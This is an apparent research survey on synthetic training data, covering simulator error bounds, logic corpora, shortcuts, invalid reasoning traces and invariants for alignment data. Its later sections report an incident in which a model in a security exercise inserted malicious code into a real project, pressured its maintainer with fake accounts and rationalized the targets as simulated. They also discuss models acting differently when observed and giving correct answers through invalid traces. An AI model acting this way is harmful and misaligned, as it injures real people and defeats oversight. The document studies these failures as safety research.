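Suppose a simulator draws a disease's infectious period from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 days and a standard deviation of 0.5. The input is a noisy estimate of that period with a standard deviation of 1 day. The best prediction weights the prior mean and the estimate by the inverse of their variances, which are 0.25 and 1. For an estimate of 7 days it is

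(4 × 5 + 1 × 7)/5 = 5.4 days

If the disease really lasts 7 days, the network's estimate will be wrong by 1.6 days. More simulations will only bring the estimate closer to 5.4 days.

Dudley and Eisenberg bound the cost of such mistakes. For a network f whose loss on any example is at most L_max,

excess error on real data ≤ excess error on simulated data + 2 L_max Δ

A network's excess error is its error beyond that of the best possible predictor for the same data. Its excess error on real data is at most its excess error on simulations plus 2Δ times the maximum loss. Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and in the real world. Better training can shrink only the excess error on simulations. If Δ is 0.05, the loss is at most 1 and the excess error on simulations is 0.01, then the excess error on real data is at most 0.11.

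The consequences depend on what is wrong:

- If the simulator includes the right mechanisms but draws some parameters too often or too rarely, the network usually still works.
- If it includes many irrelevant mechanisms, Δ can stay small, but the network has a harder task to learn.
- If it leaves out real noise or variation, the network does well on simulations and badly on real data.
- If it lacks an essential mechanism, only adding that mechanism will help.

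Removing mechanisms from a simulation one at a time can show which of them matter, but not whether the simulation lacks one. To detect a missing mechanism, Dudley and Eisenberg suggest looking for errors on real data that are consistently in the same direction.

The bound is least useful for exact invariants. A simulated pendulum without friction keeps its energy constant in every example, while a real pendulum always loses a little. The event "the energy stays exactly the same" therefore has probability 1 in the simulator and 0 in reality, so Δ is 1 however slight the friction. The bound then places no limit on the error, although a network trained on the simulator might predict the next second of the real pendulum's motion very well. Over an hour, the same network would be badly wrong because it had learned the simulator's law. In Dudley and Eisenberg's test, which used a noisy linear system,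 the error on the altered system rose smoothly as they changed its equations and stayed below the bound.

### When the simulator is right but incomplete

A simulator can also label every example correctly and still omit some inputs that occur in practice. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, studied this case for binary classifiers. They assume that each input has the same label probabilities in the synthetic and the real data, so their results do not cover a simulator with a false law or symmetry.

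If the synthetic inputs cover the real ones, good performance on synthetic data carries over to real data. For example, if no kind of input is more than ten times as common in reality as in the synthetic data, the excess error rate on real data is at most ten times that on synthetic data. Training on more synthetic examples can then reduce both.

That guarantee fails without coverage. A flexible enough classifier can be almost perfect on the synthetic inputs and wrong on nearly all the real inputs the synthetic data don't cover, even if each of those real inputs is very close to a synthetic one. No test on synthetic data could detect this, because a good classifier and a bad one would differ only on the inputs that are missing from that data.

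Limiting which functions the classifier can represent restores a guarantee. Odunlami and colleagues prove this for functions that cannot change too quickly between nearby inputs, so a correct answer for one input also determines the answers for inputs close to it. An architecture that exactly enforces a symmetry does the same for transformed copies of an input, provided the symmetry actually holds.

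To see how often coverage fails, the group took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears and had four image generators recreate them from written descriptions. Another network could tell the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly, which suggests that the generated images did not cover the real ones. The group then deliberately trained a bad classifier on correctly labeled generated images and wrongly labeled photographs. In the most extreme case, it misclassified 99.25% of photographs and at most 0.5% of generated images.

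Ordinary training did not produce anything like this. The group trained 90 different networks on generated images alone, and those with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on photographs (R² up to 0.92, depending on the generator). Odunlami and colleagues attribute this to the inductive biases of neural networks, since the synthetic data alone cannot explain it. Why those biases help so much is an open question, and the group still recommends testing on real data.

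## Logical consistency in synthetic reasoning data

Unlike a physics simulator, a generator of logical arguments doesn't have to describe the world accurately. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and this depends only on the form of the statements. "All otters are planets and all planets sing, so all otters sing" is a valid argument. A program can therefore write any number of valid arguments, and check a model's arguments, without any facts about otters or planets.

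### How a program writes a valid example

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, built a generator called FLD (Formal Logic Deduction). It grows a proof by choosing deduction rules at random and joining them together. It then adds distractors, which are facts that resemble the useful ones but do not help. Finally, it turns each formula into English with a template such as "If A, then B" and fills the template with random phrases. A small example in the same style has four facts:

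1. The kettle sings and the lamp votes.
2. If the kettle sings, the harbor melts.
3. If the harbor melts, the violin sneezes.
4. If the kettle sings and the piano sleeps, the harbor melts.

The hypothesis is that the violin sneezes. Fact 1 implies that the kettle sings. Adding fact 2 implies that the harbor melts, and adding fact 3 implies that the violin sneezes. Fact 4 is a distractor, since the facts don't establish whether the piano sleeps.

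The label for this example is "proved." If the hypothesis were that the violin does not sneeze, the label would be "disproved." If the generator deletes fact 2, the label becomes "unknown," because the remaining facts don't determine whether the violin sneezes. A model cannot answer from memory because the phrases are nonsense.

There are infinitely many valid deduction rules, so no dataset can contain them all. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that a small set of basic rules, the axioms of first-order logic, can reproduce every other valid rule in a series of steps. Morishita and colleagues built their proofs from these axioms, expecting a model that mastered them to handle other rules too.

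### Transfer to other problems

The group trained T5, a small language model, on one logic corpus and then gave it 300 examples from another. A test problem counted as solved only if the answer and the whole proof were correct. Models trained on the axioms averaged 81.3% across six corpora. Models trained on RuleTaker, an older corpus with only two deduction rules, averaged 78.5%, and models without logic training averaged 62.6%. On a corpus of rules chosen for teaching critical thinking, the axiom-trained model scored 93.6%, almost matching the 94.0% scored by a model trained on that corpus.

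The advantage disappeared on EntailmentBank, a set of human-written proofs. On its easiest task, training on the axioms raised accuracy from 36.8% to 39.2%, and training on RuleTaker raised it to 39.4%. People skip steps, so one human step may correspond to many axiom steps, and the models were bad at long proofs. Even after training on proofs up to eight levels deep, the axiom-trained model solved 96% of one-level proofs, 24% of three-level proofs and almost none with six or more levels. With about ten rules at each level, there are very roughly 10⁸ possible eight-level proofs, compared with 2⁸ = 256 with two rules.

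Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, proposed four design principles for such data:

- Fill the formulas with arbitrary content, so that the model learns that a rule applies to any statement.
- Include premises that are not sufficient for the conclusion.
- Use many deduction rules and proofs of many lengths.
- Express each formula in many different ways.

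Researchers trained Llama 3.1 models on 100,000 examples and tested them on 31 benchmarks. To see which features of the corpus mattered, they also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on versions that each lacked one feature.

| Training data | Average, all benchmarks | Average, logic benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No logic training | 47.9 | 42.8 |
| Full corpus | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| Vocabulary of only 100 words | 51.4 | 52.2 |
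| No distractors | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| Two deduction rules instead of about 50 | 50.7 | 50.4 |
| One-step proofs only | 51.1 | 51.5 |
| One wording per formula | 51.3 | 52.2 |

Removing any one feature reduced the 4.1-point gain by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Distractors mattered most, probably because they show the model when not to draw a conclusion. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on the full corpus raised its average score by 8.7 points on logic, 6.2 on coding and 3.3 on math, but only 0.8 on a mixed group that includes science and commonsense questions.

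Practice with the format of logic problems cannot explain much of this gain, because another synthetic logic corpus, PARARULE-Plus, improved the same model by only 0.4 points overall. Without an optimizer that kept the weights close to their original values, models trained on the nonsense facts did worse than models without that training, presumably because the nonsense displaced real knowledge.

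### Puzzles with automatic checkers

Later work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) assembled 35 types of puzzle, including Sudoku, ciphers and working out who is lying, each with a program that checks answers. A response earns a reward of 1 if it has the right format and the correct answer, and 0 otherwise, so the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is valid.

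Their best-controlled experiment compared two 32-billion-parameter models trained for the same number of steps, one on math and code and the other on math, code and puzzles.

| Benchmark | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (logic) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |

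Many of the SynLogic puzzle types come from BBEH and KOR-Bench. SynLogic checked that no test question appeared in the training data, but the model was trained on the same kinds of puzzle. GPQA Diamond is the only benchmark here whose subject is outside all the training data, and the model gained 2.3 points on it.

People have to write each SynLogic generator by hand, which limits the variety. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, used AI agents to write new generators and checkers, expanding 400 types of puzzle to 953. An 8-billion-parameter base model trained on the new puzzles scored 2.0 points higher on logic and 3.0 higher on math than one trained on the original 400. The larger number of puzzles doesn't alone explain this, since 236 new puzzles also gave better average results than 236 old ones. A stronger version of the model, which could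 already reason at length, scored 1.7 points higher on logic and 0.2 higher on math with the new puzzles than with the old ones. Compared with no further training, the new puzzles added 0.5 points on logic and 1.6 on math.

*ReSyn* (2026) also generates puzzle environments automatically and reports relative gains of 14% on the logic benchmark BBH and 27% on its harder successor, BBEH. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) found that training on questions about fictional people and things helped models answer real questions that require combining several facts.

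Automatic generation makes validity less certain. FLD's labels are correct by construction, whereas the agents' labels come from a majority vote among independently written solvers. If three solvers each make independent mistakes on 10% of puzzles, at most 2.8% of the majority answers are wrong. If all three misunderstand a rule in the same way, the vote doesn't catch the error. The agents' system therefore also has reviewers solve the puzzle from its text alone, and rejects the puzzle if too few of their answers match the label.

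### Shortcuts in valid data

The labels in a logic corpus can all be correct and still be predictable from an irrelevant feature. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with BERT, a 2018 language model. Each problem lists facts about a person and rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad," and the model must decide whether another fact follows. The researchers set BERT's weights by hand to prove that it has the capacity to solve all of these problems.

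They then trained BERT on examples from two generators. The facts-first generator drew facts and rules at random and derived what followed from them. The answers-first generator fixed which statements would be true and then drew facts and rules to match. Both could produce any problem of this kind, and both followed the same laws of logic. On problems that needed six steps of reasoning, a model trained on facts-first examples scored 95.5% on new examples from the same generator but 57.3% on answers-first examples. A model trained on answers-first examples scored 99.0% on new examples from its own generator and 69.2% on facts-first examples. Training on both did not fix this, as accuracy fell to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the answers-first generator.

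One shortcut was to count the rules. An extra rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more likely to be provable in problems with more rules. In the facts-first data, the correct answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80. A model that only counted rules could do very well on the longer problems. Counting and reasoning both fit much of the data, which is the underspecification described earlier.

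A developer can remove a shortcut by discarding examples until the answers are balanced. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the same answer, an even split keeps only 2(1 − p) of them, so the generator must produce

1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems. Among the facts-first problems with exactly 15 facts, p is 0.908, so the generator has to produce more than five times as many. Specifying the average length of the rules as well raises p to 0.975 and the multiple to 20. Specifying the number of rules too raises them to 0.991 and 56. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody could remove all such features together. Removing one still helped: when they balanced the answers for most numbers of rules, six-step accuracy on the answers-first examples rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

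Some newer models still depend on how their valid training problems were sampled. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems. Every training question asked for the last quantity in the chain of calculations. The models seemed to plan, because they made almost no unnecessary calculations. When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity instead, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra calculations led toward the original question. The models still usually answered correctly, so this shortcut did little harm.

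The harm was greater in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), where models learned to find routes through mazes. A small model trained only on loop-free mazes, which have just one route between any two cells, solved 80% of new loop-free mazes but none of the cave-like mazes with loops. A model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, which can produce loops, solved 62% of the caves and 41% of the loop-free mazes. After fine-tuning on loop-free mazes, Qwen3-8B, a much larger pretrained model, solved all the new mazes from the same generator, 53% of the caves and 6% of the mazes with random walls. None of these experiments used a frontier model, so they don't show how much the strongest models depend on sampling.

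### Correct answers with invalid steps

Reasoning data usually contain a trace, the written steps that lead to the answer. A generator can make both the trace and the answer valid, so researchers can corrupt one and leave the other correct.

The traces for the mazes came from A*, a standard search algorithm. It always explores next the cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance traveled from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The trace records every cell that the algorithm considers, so a program can check each step. Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces among the problems, so each maze had a correct route and the search record of an unrelated maze. The table shows the percentage of mazes that the models solved.

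| Model and training mazes | Test mazes | Routes only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, loop-free | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small, loop-free | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Small, random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | Same kind | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | Loop-free, longer corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
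| Qwen3-8B, loop-free | Caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

The small models did at least as well in these tests when trained on traces unrelated to the problem as when trained on correct ones. This may be partly because correct traces are hard for the models to generate. Across all the test mazes, the loop-free model trained on correct traces produced malformed text in 36% of its responses, compared with 10% for the model trained on swapped traces.

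Qwen did better with correct traces than with swapped traces on all five kinds of maze, and worse with swapped traces than with no traces on four of the five. The researchers regard these results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but the two sets of results seem to differ. Qwen could already find routes well after training on routes alone, so extra text before the answer was less useful, and the irrelevant traces apparently only interfered.

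Pretrained models can learn from reasoning traces that contain some false statements. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long solutions to math problems and on versions of them corrupted in several ways.

| Training solutions | Average on four math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
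| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 |

In this experiment, the relations between steps mattered more than whether each step was true. The model had already learned arithmetic in pretraining, and training on a few thousand false sums did not undo that. The solutions were useful as examples of how to work through a long problem, including when to check a result or try another approach. The order of the steps conveys that information, so shuffling them removed the whole benefit even though each step was unchanged.

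Puduppully and colleagues ran a similar test on models without any pretraining. They trained the models on problems that needed up to 15 operations and tested them on problems that needed up to 23. They compared correct traces with swapped traces and with traces whose opening sentences were scrambled. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

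| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped with another problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Swapped traces were no better than no traces here. Accuracy with them averaged 82% within the training range, but only because most of those problems were short enough to solve without a trace. Long problems required relevant steps. The models with scrambled openings produced no valid traces, yet with 10% scrambling they answered as accurately as the model trained on correct traces. A trace can therefore carry useful intermediate results without being a valid derivation.

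Training only on valid traces did not ensure valid traces on harder problems. Among this model's correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% on those with 20 and 31.6% on those with 23. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces were well formed and had correct arithmetic, and the error appeared only when a program compared them with the problem. For example, if a classroom has 12 desks and 12 chairs, a step might use the number of chairs where it needs the number of desks. The answer is right, but the same reasoning would fail if the two numbers differed. Someone who monitors a model by reading its traces therefore cannot rely on correct answers as evidence that the steps are sound, especially on unfamiliar problems.

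Rewarding only the answers can make this worse. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model trained on mazes with random walls, its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. The model trained on loop-free mazes also became more accurate, but its share of correct routes with a valid trace stayed at about 98%.

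Reinforcement learning can also restore most of the accuracy lost to false training traces. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic mistakes into solutions to school math problems and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on them. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. The model solved 43.6% of the problems when fine-tuned on correct solutions, but an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. After reinforcement learning on uncorrupted problems, models from both groups solved about 60%. Even the worst of the 360 models fine-tuned on corrupted solutions scored less than two percentage points below the one fine-tuned on correct solutions.

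Reinforcement learning alone reached only 35.0%, so the model did need some fine-tuning first. But fine-tuning on eight very short addition examples with wrong sums raised the final result to 69.3%, higher than fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions did. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the layout of a solution and reinforcement learning taught the reasoning. The answers used for rewards were always correct, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn to reason when those are wrong too. It also used only one small model and one dataset.

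Developers can reward valid reasoning steps as well as correct answers. *VeriLogic* (2026) translates a model's reasoning into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and gives feedback on individual lines of reasoning as well as on the whole response. This improved the accuracy of three models on six logic benchmarks.

### Consistency across separate answers

A model can reason validly within each answer and still contradict itself between answers. It might say in one conversation that a bridge opened in 1932 and in another that the bridge was built after the Second World War. If statement A implies statement B, consistent probabilities must satisfy

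p(A) ≤ p(B)

Ordinary training on facts does not ensure that a model is logically consistent. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" usually failed to learn that B is A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues propose one remedy in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024). They start with a set of statements and ask the language model to generate others that these imply or contradict. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true. A program then looks for the most probable combination of true and false labels that contains no contradiction, and the model is trained on the statements labeled true.

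Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "peanuts grow on trees" and 0.2 to "peanuts form above ground," which the first statement implies. If we multiply the probabilities as though they were independent, the consistent combinations score as follows:

| Peanuts grow on trees | Peanuts form above ground | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| False | True | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
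| False | False | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

The method rejects both statements, although the model initially gave the first a probability above 50%. If a trusted source supplies the starting statements, the program fixes them as true, and the model learns them and their implications. A mistake in the source then spreads too, because false statements can be consistent with each other.

With trusted starting statements, the method improved accuracy by 3% to 26% on three datasets, which tested claim checking, fact updating and the reversal curse. With statements that the model had generated itself, accuracy at checking claims rose by 12%. Not all of these gains show that consistency spread to untrained facts. In the reversal curse test, the method may generate the tested fact and train on it directly, because "B is A" is the most obvious implication of "A is B." That would still be useful to a developer,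 but it would not test whether the model tends to draw such conclusions on its own.

Diego Calanzone, Stefano Teso and Antonio Vergari put the rule into the loss instead, in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2024). If we treat two statements as independent, the probability that the model's answers obey "A implies B" is

P = 1 − p(A)(1 − p(B))

and the loss is −log P. With p(A) = 0.9 and p(B) = 0.3, P is only 0.37. Training can increase it by raising p(B) or lowering p(A), and the rule doesn't determine which of the two is correct. A model could even satisfy every such implication by rejecting every statement, so training needs known facts too.

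After training on a limited set of facts, their models were also more consistent about unseen facts that were similar in meaning. This is better evidence that consistency can spread to closely related facts, but it gives little reason to expect that training on one subject would make a model consistent about an unrelated one.

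## What could count as an invariant of values

A program can check data against the rules of geometry, physics and logic. Nobody has comparable rules for good values, so a developer who wants to build invariants into a language model's alignment data must first decide what should stay the same. Candidates include indifference to irrelevant features, coherence of preferences, and agreement between a model's moral judgments and its behavior.

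### Indifference to irrelevant features

This candidate has the same form as a symmetry, f(gx) = f(x), but g now changes only features of a request that don't affect the right answer. Suppose a landlord asks a model whether she may keep a tenant's deposit to pay for repainting. The advice should not depend on whether the tenant is called Emily or Fatima, on a spelling mistake, or on a note that a researcher will read the reply.

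Models have failed even easy versions of this test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers.

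Being observed is a harder case. A model should behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. But it also needs to notice whether it is in a security exercise, because breaking into a computer is acceptable in an exercise that the owner has agreed to and wrong otherwise. Most exercises are also observed, so a developer who trains a model to ignore every sign of a test may also teach it to ignore whether it is in an exercise.

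### Coherent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) calls a model's preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A utility function can then represent these preferences by giving preferred outcomes higher numbers.

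To see how much transitivity rules out, suppose a buyer asks about a used car that was once in a flood. The seller's assistant can disclose the damage, evade the question or lie. If we ignore ties, the three pairwise choices between these responses can form 2³ = 8 patterns.

| Disclose or evade | Evade or lie | Disclose or lie | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Evade | Disclose | Disclose, evade, lie |
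| Disclose | Lie | Disclose | Disclose, lie, evade |
| Evade | Evade | Disclose | Evade, disclose, lie |
| Evade | Evade | Lie | Evade, lie, disclose |
| Disclose | Lie | Lie | Lie, disclose, evade |
| Evade | Lie | Lie | Lie, evade, disclose |
| Disclose | Evade | Lie | None (cycle) |
| Evade | Lie | Disclose | None (cycle) |

Transitivity excludes the two cycles and leaves six orders, including the most honest one and its reverse. Reversing every choice in a transitive pattern gives another transitive pattern, so transitivity cannot distinguish a set of values from its opposite.

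With ten options, only about one in ten million patterns of pairwise choices is transitive, but transitivity still allows all 3,628,800 possible orders of the options. It also predicts only some choices. If a model chooses disclosing over evading and evading over lying, transitivity requires it to choose disclosing over lying. If it chooses both disclosing and lying over evading, transitivity allows either choice between disclosing and lying.

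Transitivity can also conflict with other aims. Suppose three residents rank a park, a library and a clinic as follows:

- park, library, clinic
- library, clinic, park
- clinic, park, library

Two of the three residents prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the park. A model that always sides with the majority will have cyclic preferences, even though each resident's preferences are transitive. Models' own choices may also mix several rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several underlying orders predict those choices better than one does.

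### Preferences that are coherent and objectionable

Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Random choices among three outcomes would form a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight patterns are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

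The utilities also implied exchange rates between human lives. The group fitted the utility of saving N people from a country with the formula

U(N) = a ln N + b

If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, then saving one Japanese person has the same utility as saving ten Americans, because ln 10 is about 2.3. That was roughly the exchange rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Its utility was also higher for its own well-being than for that of a middle-class American. These preferences were indefensible, even though they were coherent enough to yield an exchange rate.

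Critics dispute how much such utilities mean. Khan and colleagues found that the main results did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed that models sometimes chose "A" whatever it stood for, and they interpreted this as indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 preference. This is a reasonable way to estimate a preference, but it removes sensitivity to option order before coherence is tested. In Mazeika and colleagues' own checks, GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and several wordings.

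Choices can also look coherent when numerical judgments do not. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, it should also estimate that the person would pay $20 to exchange the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested relations like this one in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the judgments.

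Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found coherent choices in seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of choices not used to fit them. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work was judged best. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

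Outcomes had some effect on the quality of the work. When success would fund something plainly harmful, the judges preferred that work to work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. The experiment measured effort at writing, and a preference might influence which action a model chooses without influencing how well it writes. Still, even if a developer made a model's stated preferences perfectly coherent, they might not govern its conduct.

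### When a model acts against its own judgment

The remaining candidate requires that a model never take an action it would call wrong if asked about the same situation. For example, if it says reading a colleague's private messages is wrong, it should not read them to finish a task sooner.

The hard case is when the judgment is bad. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to report Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but protects him. Huck could make his belief and actions consistent by changing his belief or by turning Jim in.

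A gap between judgment and action came to light after a security exercise in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise.

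Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in a simulator without internet access, as described in the full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

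With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 trials.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

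Making the models' judgments and actions agree would not necessarily have helped. When little evidence was added, Mythos 5's answers and actions agreed more often, because it tended to both misjudge the attack and carry it out. As it continued with the task, it also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common one in Mythos 5's answers relied on the presence of a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. Training that rewards only agreement could encourage this kind of rationalization.

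The report suggests that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalized better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but its researchers didn't know enough about the training to confirm this. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued the attack. It also reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, so its better behavior may depend on being observed.

### The argument for constraining alignment data

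*Making alignment a law of the universe*, an essay on training data, compares aligned conduct to gravity. A language model learns that objects fall because this helps it predict a great deal of text. The essay proposes revising training text so that good conduct is just as useful for prediction. Applied to invariants, the argument needs five premises:

1. Developers know some invariants of good conduct.
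2. A generator can produce data that obey them.
3. A model trained on those data acquires the invariants.
4. The invariants hold on out-of-distribution inputs.
5. They determine enough of the model's behavior to matter.

The argument depends on all five. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 33%.

### Deciding what is irrelevant

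Experiments can establish a symmetry in physics, but whether a feature of a moral question is irrelevant is often itself a moral question. A user's profession should not affect whether a model tells the truth, but it may rightly affect how much the model says about lethal doses of a sedative. People can also disagree about how far to trust a user who claims to be a nurse.

If a model advises against penicillin because of a suspected allergy, a negative allergy test should change its advice, but a user repeating the request more angrily should not. A generator that keeps the advice the same in both cases would train the model to ignore evidence, much as labeling an upside-down 6 as a 6 teaches a classifier to misread 9s.

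Some invariants are easy to identify. Hardly anyone thinks that spelling or the order of the options should change a moral judgment, so developers can enforce those invariants and leave disputed features alone. But this approach leaves out many of the features that matter most in serious cases, such as who is asking and whether a situation is real.

### Enforcing a rule without knowing the answers

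Alignment data usually have no equivalent of a physics simulator. Another language model may write the scenarios, and its paraphrases can change the meaning. *Making alignment a law of the universe* concedes that nobody can specify in advance how a model should behave in every situation.

However, a generator can enforce a relation between answers without knowing which answers are correct, as Abu-Mostafa's hints did. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) describes a way to do this for transitivity. A program has a model compare every pair of options, then groups any options connected by a cycle. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but prefers all three to D, the program puts A, B and C in one group above D. Treating the options within a group as tied removes the cycle.

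Observation is much harder to handle this way. A generator can write scenarios in which nobody seems to be watching, but training still scores every response, so the data can vary only whether the model appears to be observed. A model that can recognize training could satisfy the invariant on every example and still act differently in actual use.

### Learning the rule or something simpler

Even perfect data may not teach the intended rule, because of the underspecification described earlier. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, add that learning can favor a simple solution over a more accurate one. In Bayesian learning from n examples, each solution has a cost of approximately

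nℓ + λ ln n

where ℓ is its average loss and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the lowest cost is the most probable.

Suppose the intended rule is "be honest" and a simpler solution is "be honest when the user seems able to check". If the simpler solution's average loss is 0.01 higher and its λ is 10 lower, the costs are equal when

0.01n = 10 ln n

or at about 9,100 examples. With fewer examples, the simpler solution is more probable, even though the data contain evidence against it. If both solutions fit the data equally well, the simpler one is favored however many examples there are. The formula is an approximation for large n, and ordinary training is not exact Bayesian inference, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

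If the developer adds more cases in which users cannot check the answer, the simpler solution makes more mistakes. If its extra loss rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the intended rule would become more probable than the simpler solution after about 650 examples instead of 9,100. Developers can also check whether a model has learned an invariant by testing it on new pairs of inputs, as experiments on consistency training do.

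### Training on more varied scenarios

For the same reason, varied scenarios might help an invariant hold out of distribution. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognize forks. If it has seen only forks with three to five tines, it may not recognize one with six, so its training should include unusual forks. Training should also vary the lighting, viewing angle and surface pattern, so the network learns to ignore them.

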